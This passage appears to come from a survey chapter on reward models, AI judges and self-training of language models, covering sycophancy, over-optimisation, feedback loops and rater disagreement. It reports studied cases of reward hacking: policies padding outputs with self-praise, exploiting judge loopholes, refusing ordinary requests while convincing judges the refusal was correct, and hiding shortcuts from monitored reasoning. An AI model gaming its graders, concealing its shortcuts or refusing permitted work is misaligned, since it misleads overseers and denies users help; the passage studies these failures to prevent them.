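The average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers depends on how strong people's preferences are as well as how often they choose agreement. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits those preferences, the gap equals the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer. Suppose people choose agreement 60% of the time on nine out of ten pairs of answers, but choose the correction 99% of the time on the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09,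 so corrections receive a slightly higher reward on average.

Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. A labeller may find such an answer more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, though they didn't test this. Users of a chat service do this when they rate answers to their own prompts. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after giving short-term user feedback too much weight.

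Their experiments used prompts in which a user was mistaken about a factual question. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the mistake had the higher average score.

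The researchers then tested whether this difference predicted the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher, and applied best-of-N selection to new answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. An average over all prompts could hide this, because a fall in one group can offset a rise in the other. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version before it.

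This is good evidence that a reward gap changes behaviour, but weaker evidence about where the gap comes from, because the researchers did not trace the reward models' scores back to particular labels.

#### Would AI feedback avoid it?

Shapira and colleagues see the results as evidence for feedback based on explicit rules or oversight by models, which might avoid the labellers' bias. A judge instructed to check an answer against a reference is less likely to favour answers that spare the user's feelings, and a developer can rewrite a rule more easily than change the habits of a large group of labellers.

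On the other reading, the training method causes the amplification, and changing the labeller only changes which traits are amplified. The covariance formula contains no term for who wrote the labels. Model judges have their own biases, as the evidence on order, length and shared errors shows, and many learned to judge from human preferences. For example, Anthropic's over-trained constitutional policies developed their stock reassurance when trained on harmlessness labels written by a model.

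Both readings can be right. AI feedback should reduce sycophancy if the judge rewards agreement less than people do, but a developer has to measure that for the particular judge. This takes fairly little work, because it needs only a set of answers that agree with the user or correct them, and the judge's scores for those answers. A similar set of padded and unpadded answers would test for the bias in the worked example.

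A developer who finds such a bias can subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer with the trait. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops the trait from growing:

penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight with the trait ÷ average weight without it)

In the padding example, the penalty is 0.2, which cancels the bonus and keeps padding at 20%. The penalty is zero if the trait would not have grown without it. The method depends on a detector that can recognise the trait reliably, which is difficult for agreement because it is often implicit. The detector also makes mistakes, and the policy can learn to exploit them just as it exploits the judge's.

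### When the score rises and quality falls

A policy's measured reward can keep rising while the true quality of its answers falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this *reward over-optimisation* and attributes it to optimising a flawed score too hard. In an early example, OpenAI's summarisation policies improved at first and then got worse.

A lemma from Shapira and colleagues helps explain why quality often rises before it falls. As β increases, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with the reward among the current policy's answers. The measured reward's covariance with itself is its variance, which can't be negative, so the average measured reward never falls. True quality rises only while better answers still tend to get higher scores. Once the policy rarely writes poor answers, the remaining differences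 in score may come mostly from the reward model's mistakes.

Suppose the starting model writes three kinds of answer. Poor answers have a quality of 0 and a score of 0, and make up 60% of the total. Good answers have a quality of 1 and a score of 1, and make up 39.9%. The remaining 0.1% exploit a flaw in the reward model, so they have a quality of −1 but a score of 1.5. The formula for the best policy gives these results:

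| β | Average score | Average quality | Share exploiting the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 1.14 | 0.46 | 27% |
| 20 | 1.49 | −0.96 | 98% |

Up to β = 5, the score tracks quality closely. A developer who looked only at the score would see steady progress from β = 5 to β = 20, but by β = 20 nearly every answer is an exploit.

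#### How much optimisation the labels support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in 2022. They used a fixed reward model in place of people to label the training data for other reward models, then optimised policies against those models. The policies' scores from the fixed model at first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of their KL divergence from the starting model, then fell. Later researchers found a similar rise and fall with methods such as DPO.

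Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully drift given the number of labels. In their theoretical model, the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√(min(K, log M))

where K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of labelled comparisons. The formula implies that a developer should let K grow only as fast as log M. A smaller K wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted their experiments well, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model of 70 billion parameters.

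Adding more labels, even cheap AI ones, therefore brings only slow gains. If every comparison is relevant to the prompt, going from 64,000 labels to 6.4 million raises the achievable improvement by about 19%. This estimate is optimistic for biased judges, because the analysis allows for noise in the labels but not bias.

#### A replication with judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models as judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. They used these judges to train three different policies and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

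The first set of judges gave scores without writing out their reasoning. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the fall, and neither did giving a judge rubrics written by the gold-standard model.

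Judges that reasoned before scoring only appeared to solve the problem. The gold-standard judge's scores now rose as well, but one of the policies had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that convinced judges the refusal was correct. The researchers read more than 100 of its answers and found this in every one. The gold-standard judge still missed the trick after they rewrote its instructions to warn against it.

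The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, this policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. The policy was a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and it outranked much stronger models.

The first reasoning judges had been trained on the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, the policies again scored well with the judge used in their training and badly with the gold-standard judge. One possible explanation is that the first reasoning judges had learned the gold-standard judge's flaws along with its standards, so a policy that learned to exploit one could also exploit the other.

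The judges' accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor predictor of these failures. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, the best reasoning judge scored 89.3 and the judge with rubrics scored 89.7, but the policies they trained failed in different ways. The experiment also reveals a weakness in this line of research, including the work of Gao and of Aouad. These studies usually measure "true" quality with another model, which a policy may also learn to fool. Here, the researchers discovered the failure by reading the answers.

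### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge may have many flaws, and a policy exploits only some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their judges checked answers to mathematics problems against a reference answer, but sometimes accepted worthless responses, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:".

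For each kind of worthless answer, the researchers measured how often the starting policy wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these rates to get its *exposure*, expressed as the expected number of rewarded answers per training step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that made up 4% of answers and was accepted 60% of the time would earn about six rewards per step. One that made up 0.3% and was accepted 90% of the time would earn fewer than one.

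The researchers ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. In 12 of them, a policy learned to exploit a flaw. The pattern with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six. This is close to what the covariance formula predicts, since a trait grows only if it is both present in the starting model and well rewarded.

The more accurate judge was sometimes easier to exploit. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another was 93.3% accurate, and a policy exploited it in only one of three runs. The first judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the second.

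Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. On a hard problem, most of the other answers in a GRPO group fail, so a worthless answer that the judge accepts receives about 2.6 times the advantage it would on an easy problem. Unfortunately, developers have the most to gain from training on hard problems.

Blocking a flaw doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In two further runs, the researchers rejected the pattern that had become dominant before, and another replaced it after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Even without a block, a pattern that the judge accepts more often can replace the first one later in training.

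The researchers had to plant the worthless answers through fine-tuning, because the original model almost never wrote them (19 times in 174,760 answers). They also tested only one small policy and 14 known patterns. The results don't show how often such exploitation arises naturally, but they suggest that a developer should test the judge on answers the policy writes.

### Self-praise and hidden shortcuts

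Similar problems occur in training larger systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

During training, the policy began to add self-praise to the predicted output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both changes raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. Real programs also print success messages, which may have made the praise harder for the judge to detect.

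The team made three changes. Where automatic checks were possible, it combined the judge's scores with rewards from those checks in a ratio of nine to one. It told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable, so praise there earned nothing. It also separated the prediction from the policy's reasoning and showed the judge only the prediction. The first two changes relied on a correct answer to compare with, which many open-ended tasks lack.

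Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. The share of shortcuts it failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

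Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from the model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. Anyone who judged the run by its written reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

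If the signs of cheating reflect the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the policy took at the start, the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the policy mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the policy to mention its cheating less often, though it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts.

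Google cites this result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Without that penalty, training is less likely to teach a model to hide its shortcuts, and people or other models can still look for them in the reasoning.

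## Whether errors build up over repeated rounds

Developers often repeat this process for several *rounds*. In each round, the policy writes answers, something labels them, and training produces a new policy. An error from one round can affect the next, because the new policy writes the next set of answers and may also label them.

A simple formula shows what could happen:

b(t+1) = a × b(t) + c

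Here b(t) is the error after round t, c is the fresh error that each round adds, and a is the factor by which each round multiplies the old error. Whenever a is below 1, the error levels off at c ÷ (1 − a). Suppose c is 1 and the policy starts with no error. If a is 0.5, the error goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and levels off at 2. If a is 1, it reaches 10 after ten rounds. If a is 1.2, it reaches about 26 after ten rounds and keeps growing faster.

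Real training is not this regular, and a model has many kinds of error. But the formula separates the quality of the labels, which determines c, from how much old error survives each round, which determines a. It also gives a rough way to estimate a, because each increase is a times the one before. If a score for padding rises by two points in one round and one point in the next, a is about 0.5, and the score should rise by only about one more point over all later rounds.

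### A model that grades its own answers

In one of the Google trials, a policy improved by learning from the scores of a frozen copy of itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University let the judge change along with the policy. They were concerned that a fixed reward model trained on human labels would limit how good a policy could become.

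Their method still starts with human data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They also trained it to grade answers, using 1,630 model-written evaluations whose scores agreed with human rankings of those answers.

In each round, a separate model writes new prompts by imitating existing ones. The policy writes four answers to each prompt and scores them out of five, with one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It scores every answer three times, and the researchers average the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a labelled pair for DPO, unless their scores are equal. The researchers ran two such rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

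| Measure | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, according to GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics problems solved (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The policy became a slightly better judge even though the two rounds included no new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because it improved at following instructions in general, and grading is one instruction-following task. However, they tested its grading on a fixed set of answers from Open Assistant, so the result doesn't show whether the policy could spot the faults in its own newer answers.

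Length is the clearest example of a trait that might be compounding. It rose by 460 in the first round and 1,000 in the second, which would put a at about 2.2. Two increases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the second round used more training pairs. Some of the extra length may have been useful. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers, like GPT-4, found that the later versions had a larger lead over the baseline. They expected the gains to level off in practice, and they did not evaluate safety.

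### Voting instead of judging

For questions with a short final answer, a policy can supply its own reward without grading anything, and nobody has to know the right answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The policy answers the same question several times, and a program finds the most common final answer. Every attempt that reached this answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The method works when the policy's mistakes are spread across different wrong answers, because the right answer can then be the most common one even if most attempts are wrong.

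Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If six of ten attempts share one wrong answer, three are right, and one gives a different wrong answer, majority voting rewards the six. *Frequency scoring*, a softer alternative, rewards each attempt with the share of attempts that gave the same answer, so each of the six would receive 0.6 and each right attempt 0.3.

| Attempts | Correct reward | Majority vote | Frequency scoring |
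|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the same wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Three with the right answer | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| One with another wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Under majority voting, nine of the ten rewards are wrong by 1 point, so the average error is 0.9. Under frequency scoring, the average error is (6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.58.

Frequency scoring's smaller error helps less than it appears to. With GRPO, the popular wrong answer gets an advantage of 0.82 under majority voting and 0.78 under frequency scoring, so training makes that answer more likely at almost the same rate. Frequency scoring does penalize the right answer less, giving it an advantage of −0.89 instead of −1.22. But if the six matching attempts had been right, majority voting would have made no errors, and frequency scoring would have had an average error of 0.34.

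*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, continued training on a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The policy can also learn to give matching answers without trying to solve the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained this way on science questions. On a question about preparing a sucrose solution, the model calculated the correct amount, 68.4 g, but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. All its attempts gave the same answer, so it received the full reward.

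### The self-confirming loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures to diagnose this kind of failure. *Reward noise* is the average gap between the reward given and the correct one, as in the 0.9 and 0.58 above. *Coupling* is how closely the reward matches the one the policy would have given itself, and it equals 1 when the policy's own vote alone determines the reward.

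The remaining measure is *skew*, which shows whether the errors lean towards over-rewarding wrong answers or under-rewarding right ones. If a policy is right 60% of the time and reward errors are random, there should be 1.5 times (0.6 ÷ 0.4) as much under-rewarding as over-rewarding. A lower ratio means the errors lean towards over-rewarding.

To separate the effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems with known answers and deliberately altered the correct rewards. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. At the same noise level, over-rewarding did more harm than under-rewarding. Stronger coupling helped on questions where the policy's majority answer was right and hurt on the others.

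Over-rewarding a wrong answer is worse than under-rewarding a right one because it makes the wrong answer more common, so that answer wins the next vote by a larger margin. When a right answer is under-rewarded, the model misses a chance to learn something useful.

In another experiment, the researchers trained with majority voting and used the known answers to correct some of the rewards. Accuracy was 57.6% with no corrections and 74.8% when they corrected every under-reward. Correcting a random 30% of the over-rewards gave 75.4%, and correcting all of them gave 96.0%. This comparison exaggerates how much more harm a single over-reward does than a single under-reward, because once nearly every attempt gives the same wrong answer, there are many over-rewards to correct and hardly any right answers left to under-reward. The runs with constant noise are better evidence.

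They address this by pooling votes from several copies of the policy. The copies start out identical but train on different questions, so they gradually make different mistakes. The reward is close to a majority vote when the pool's confidence is high. As confidence falls, the reward relies more on frequencies, and training uses fewer of the answers that match the winning one. At the end, the researchers merge the copies into one model.

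| Reward used in training (arithmetic problems) | Average accuracy | At least one of 16 attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Majority vote of one model | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Pooled votes of four copies | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| Known answers | 93.2% | 95.5% |

The last column shows that the model's answers became less varied after it trained on its own majority vote. The starting model was unreliable, but it could solve 89% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training, that figure was only about three points above the model's average accuracy, so it was giving much the same answer every time. It had become more accurate on average but had lost right answers that it used to find occasionally. Pooling votes from copies of the model recovered some of them. On competition mathematics, where the researchers trained a larger model, training on pooled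 votes came much closer to training on known answers, with an average accuracy of 37.5% compared with 38.9%. Copies of one model still share many blind spots, which voting among them cannot reveal.

### Why wrong votes can still train a better model

Other experiments suggest that wrong votes do much less damage than the single-question analysis implies. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each update combines the gradients from hundreds of questions and changes parameters that affect the answers to all of them. In their measurements, a question's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's answers to that question. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it shifts the parameters in the same direction as other wrong votes.

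They tested this by calculating the update that each kind of reward would produce from the same set of answers. They compared its direction with that of the update from known answers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. (The figures include a correction for the noise of sampling only some questions.)

| Reward | Share of rewards wrong | Match with the correct direction |
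|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct rewards, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

(The value slightly above 1 is a sampling error.) Random errors left the direction intact, while the same number of errors that followed a shared rule nearly destroyed it. This is the earlier distinction between label noise and label bias, measured here in the training update itself. Majority-vote errors behaved like noise, and the result held for all five models the researchers examined.

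Training a model on its own majority votes can even correct a wrong majority. The researchers tested their main model on 66 difficult problems outside its training data that its majority vote initially got wrong. After 20 training steps, the majority was right on 13 of them.

They also found that errors built up over nine steps, but more slowly than the correct signal. If the errors of successive steps were unrelated, their total should grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, and if they all pointed the same way, it would grow in direct proportion. The total error grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.59, slightly faster than a random walk over the same steps (0.54), while the total correct signal grew with a power of 0.76. At those rates, going from one step to nine multiplies the error by about 3.7 and the signal by 5.3.

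Nine steps is very few, though, and the run ended after 20. On a standard math test, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting, and to 84.5% with known answers. Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain this gap, because the updates looked nearly identical at each step.

Tan and colleagues trained for much longer, on a model that got most problems wrong at first. Their arithmetic problems also repeat a few operations, such as finding a remainder. If the model used a faulty method for remainders, the majority answer would be wrong on many questions, and those errors would not cancel. Neither team tested this explanation, but it would reconcile their results.

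### What a mathematical guarantee covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect self-rewarding to be stable. It proves that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds. In the terms used here, the proof shows that a is below 1 for one kind of error, a lack of confidence.

In their analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the policy already gives it. They call the policy's most likely answer to a prompt optimal, and they count a failure when the policy gives that answer a probability below 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the failure rate after T rounds is at most

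(1 ÷ (γδ√n)) × [1 ÷ √p + √κ ÷ (1 + √(np))^((T−1)/2)]

Here n is the number of answer pairs per round, and p is the lowest probability the policy ever gives its most likely answer. γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. κ measures the starting model's uncertainty. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely answer, so it would be 2 if that probability were always 50%, and 100 if it were always 1%. If n is 10,000 and p is 0.01, each further round divides the term containing κ by about 3.3.

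The proof assumes that the model can represent the best policy for this objective, and that p and γ stay above zero for every prompt in every round. Those conditions are hard to meet with long answers. If a model gives each word of a 100-word answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With 10,000 pairs, the bound is then about 1.9 before dividing by γ and δ, which is above the maximum possible failure rate of 1.

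A more basic limitation is that the guarantee doesn't require the favourite answer to be correct. Suppose a policy names Sydney as the capital of Australia 60% of the time and Canberra 40% of the time. With this reward and β = 1, the formula for the best policy squares both probabilities and rescales them. Sydney's probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The policy has improved greatly by the theorem's measure, but its accuracy has fallen from 40% to 4%. The log-odds of the wrong answer double every round, so a is 2 for this error.

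If the policy had started at 60% for Canberra, the same process would have raised its accuracy to 96%. Rewarding confidence makes a model more confident in the answer it initially favours, so its accuracy rises on questions where that answer is right and falls where it is wrong.

### Traits across generations

A policy can pass on a manner or an attitude as well as answers to questions. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted seven traits in models and tracked them over repeated rounds. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The traits included sycophancy, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a mystical style of speech that the researchers call bliss.

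In most of the experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of the trait and had it write new text. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that text and repeated the process. A judge scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points higher than in the model fine-tuned on the initial examples.

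Traits usually persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, the researchers found only 12 cases of amplification in 270 runs. Results in chat format were similar, and the exceptions were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it had nearly vanished by the sixth generation. When the researchers repeated one such run with ten different random seeds, none reproduced the growth. With larger datasets, the bliss trait could last for 20 generations without becoming stronger.

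When traits did grow in these settings, the text usually deteriorated. One model with a superstitious trait ended up writing little except lucky emojis, a failure that would be easy to notice.

When Roe and colleagues instead used DPO and continued training from the previous round's model, traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes until they reached an extreme. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. The judge's coherence scores often stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. When the researchers restarted from the original model each round, the growth mostly disappeared.

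The padding example from the previous section shows why each round's starting point matters. One round of training on a slightly biased judge's labels raised the share of padded answers from 20% to 65%. If each later round starts from the policy the previous round produced, with the same judge and the same pressure, the share rises to 93% after the second round and 99% after the third. If every round starts from the original model instead, the share is 65% after each round.

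Yuan and colleagues also continued training from one round to the next with DPO, so the growing length of their policy's responses fits this pattern. But Roe and colleagues built a constant preference for the newest model into their labels to imitate users who always like the latest version best. They did not test whether real users or judges have this preference. Their datasets were small, and they used only 12 questions to test each trait.

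### Inheritance, collapse and curation

A model can inherit a trait from another model by training on data that appear unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this *subliminal learning* in 2025. In their best-known experiment, a model that had been given a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and another model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. The effect depended on both models sharing a base model, as models in successive rounds of self-training normally do. A filter that searches the training data for mentions of the trait would find nothing to remove. Inheritance alone doesn't make a trait stronger, but it means that developers can't conclude from clean-looking data that an unwanted trait has gone.

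Training models on the outputs of earlier models can also cause *model collapse*, in which the models gradually stop producing rare kinds of output and the quality of their output eventually degrades. Suppose 1% of a model's answers use an unusual but valid method, and the next model learns from 100 of its answers. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 uses the method, leaving the next model no example to copy. With 1,000 answers, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, though the method's share can still drift downwards over many generations.

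Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known in a 2024 article in *Nature*. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse need not happen if developers keep real data in the mixture. The formula at the start of this section shows how that could work. Suppose half of the training data are real and bring no errors. If the effect of the model-written data is proportional to their share, both a and c halve. An error that would have grown without limit with a at 1.2 now levels off at 1.25, because a is 0.6. In this example, any share of real data above one sixth would bring a below 1. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey that pure closed loops degrade but practical systems don't have to be closed. They also note that nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

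Selecting good outputs is another protection. Ferbach and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on its own outputs moves towards human preferences if people choose the best ones in every round. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) finds that this selection can fail when models also learn from each other, as they do when developers collect training data from the internet.

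As a simplified example, suppose people select a model's summaries in a way that adds one point of accuracy but removes one point of detail. A second model trains on these summaries, and some of its output returns to the first model's training data. That output passes on half of the loss of detail. It also fills the gaps with guesses, which lower accuracy by one point for every missing point of detail. The loss of detail follows the formula with a at 0.5 and c at 1, so it settles at two points. Accuracy settles at 1 − 2 = −1, so selecting for accuracy has lowered it by one point.

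Zhang and colleagues simulated two linked models and varied the strength of the link. More curation of one model improved that model whether the link was weak or strong. It also improved the other model when the link was weak, but made it worse when the link was strong. They also proved that two linked models settle into a stable state if real data make up a large enough share of each one's training data. The proof requires a mathematically well-behaved training objective, which neural networks generally lack. The models could also settle into a bad state, so the proof doesn't rule out the harm from curation.

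### When errors compound

Errors compound when they are biased the same way in each round and each round starts from the model that earlier errors have changed. The risk is greatest when the policy's own confidence also determines the reward, because more common mistakes then get a higher or more certain reward. Errors tend to level off or fade when they vary from question to question, when the developer restarts from the original model, or when each round includes enough real data or outside checks.

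A restarted model has to relearn whatever was useful in the earlier rounds. Fresh labels also matter. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current policy but much less useful for training it. A developer therefore can't avoid the loop simply by collecting all the votes in advance.

Training can break down even when the reward is sound, because the optimisation itself can be unstable. Chen and colleagues describe work by Lin on models that learned to program over successive training campaigns, with a reward from automatic checks. The success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

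The policy's own reward doesn't reliably show whether errors are building up, because agreement rises whether the policy is converging on right answers or wrong ones. Wilson and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could compare the majority-vote reward with true accuracy. The gap between the two grew from 9 to 15 percentage points in the run trained on votes, but stayed at 9 or 10 in the run trained on known answers. A developer who trains on unlabelled questions can track the same gap by holding out a set of questions with known answers.

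## What happens to disagreement between people

Questions with known answers can reveal that training is going wrong, but many requests have no answer that everyone would accept. When two labellers choose differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things.

More time or clearer instructions would settle some disagreements between labellers but not others. The hurried reader who picks the San Jose summary of the gymnastics post has made a mistake, and would probably switch after a second look. But suppose a user asks whether to move an elderly father into a care home. One labeller prefers a reply that starts from the father's wish to stay independent, and another prefers one that starts from the family's duty to keep him safe. Both could read the replies carefully, understand each other's reasons and still choose as they did.

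The labels alone don't show which kind of dispute produced them, though the number of dissenters gives a clue. If five labellers each make mistakes independently on 10% of items, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets a given item wrong but only an 8% chance that two or more do. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, therefore study items on which at least two people disagree with the majority. This rule usually misses rare views, because if 5% of people hold a view, two or more of them will be among five labellers only about 2% of the time.

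A single "correct" label per item hides disagreement between raters. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men and four women rated the offensiveness of an angry Reddit comment about men telling women what to do with their bodies, using a five-point scale. Two men chose the second-lowest point and two chose the middle. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups average 0.375 when the scale runs from 0 to 1, which hides the fact that one woman found the comment very offensive and two did not find it offensive at all. Eight people are too few to show how men and women differ in general.

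### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The fitted reward gap is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the best policy's odds of giving A are 1.5 to the power β. The policy gives A 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and about 98% at β = 10. At β = 10, the people who prefer B almost never get it, although every labeller reported their preference correctly and the reward model fitted the labels exactly.

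The same labels could come from two different populations. Perhaps 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B, so the trained policy fails the 40%. Or perhaps everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A slightly more often, so giving them all A does little harm. The reward model would be the same in both cases. If the developer keeps only the majority vote on each pair, the data no longer shows even the 60-40 split.

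Training on human labels loses disagreement between people as much as training on machine labels does. InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed, but its reward model gave each answer a single score for everybody.

Replacing labellers with a judge can also remove the record of who disagreed. If people label 1,000 pairs like this one, about 400 labels favour B, and a developer who has kept the labellers' identities can find out who chose it. A judge that shares the majority's taste may choose A all 1,000 times, and nobody can recover the minority's views from those labels later because the developer never asked them. Soft labels don't solve the problem, because a probability of 0.9 measures the judge's confidence, not the share of people who would agree. A policy trained on that label gives A 90% of the time even at β = 1, rather than about 60%. The same judge also applies its preferences to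 the pairs about care homes, poems and politics.

### More than one defensible rating

Sometimes a single rater finds more than one rating reasonable. A comment may be toxic if its author was serious and harmless if they were joking, but a form that offers only "toxic" and "not toxic" forces the rater to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves that such forms lose information that no later analysis can restore.

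Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic. They may be sure it is toxic, while the other 60% are equally sure it is harmless. Or 80% of raters may find both ratings reasonable, and half of those happen to choose "toxic". A moderator who wants to remove any comment that most people would find reasonable to call toxic should remove this one only in the second case.

People and models may resolve unclear cases differently, which affects the choice of judge. If people who are torn tend to answer "not toxic" and a judge tends to answer "toxic", they appear to disagree even when they interpret the comment the same way. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Selecting a judge by its agreement with single-choice ratings gave results up to 30% worse than selecting it by its agreement with all the ratings people found reasonable. On toxicity, the usual single-choice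 method ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small second to last, while the method using all reasonable ratings ranked Mistral Small first.

The toxicity result depends on an assumption about how many raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", because the dataset recorded only one choice per rater. In an earlier version of the study, with five judges, Claude was the best choice if that share was 20% or lower. At 30%, Mistral Small was best, and choosing Claude instead lowered agreement with human decisions by 34%. Researchers can reliably collect the missing information by letting raters tick every rating they find reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use.

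### Similar answers, and judges where people differ

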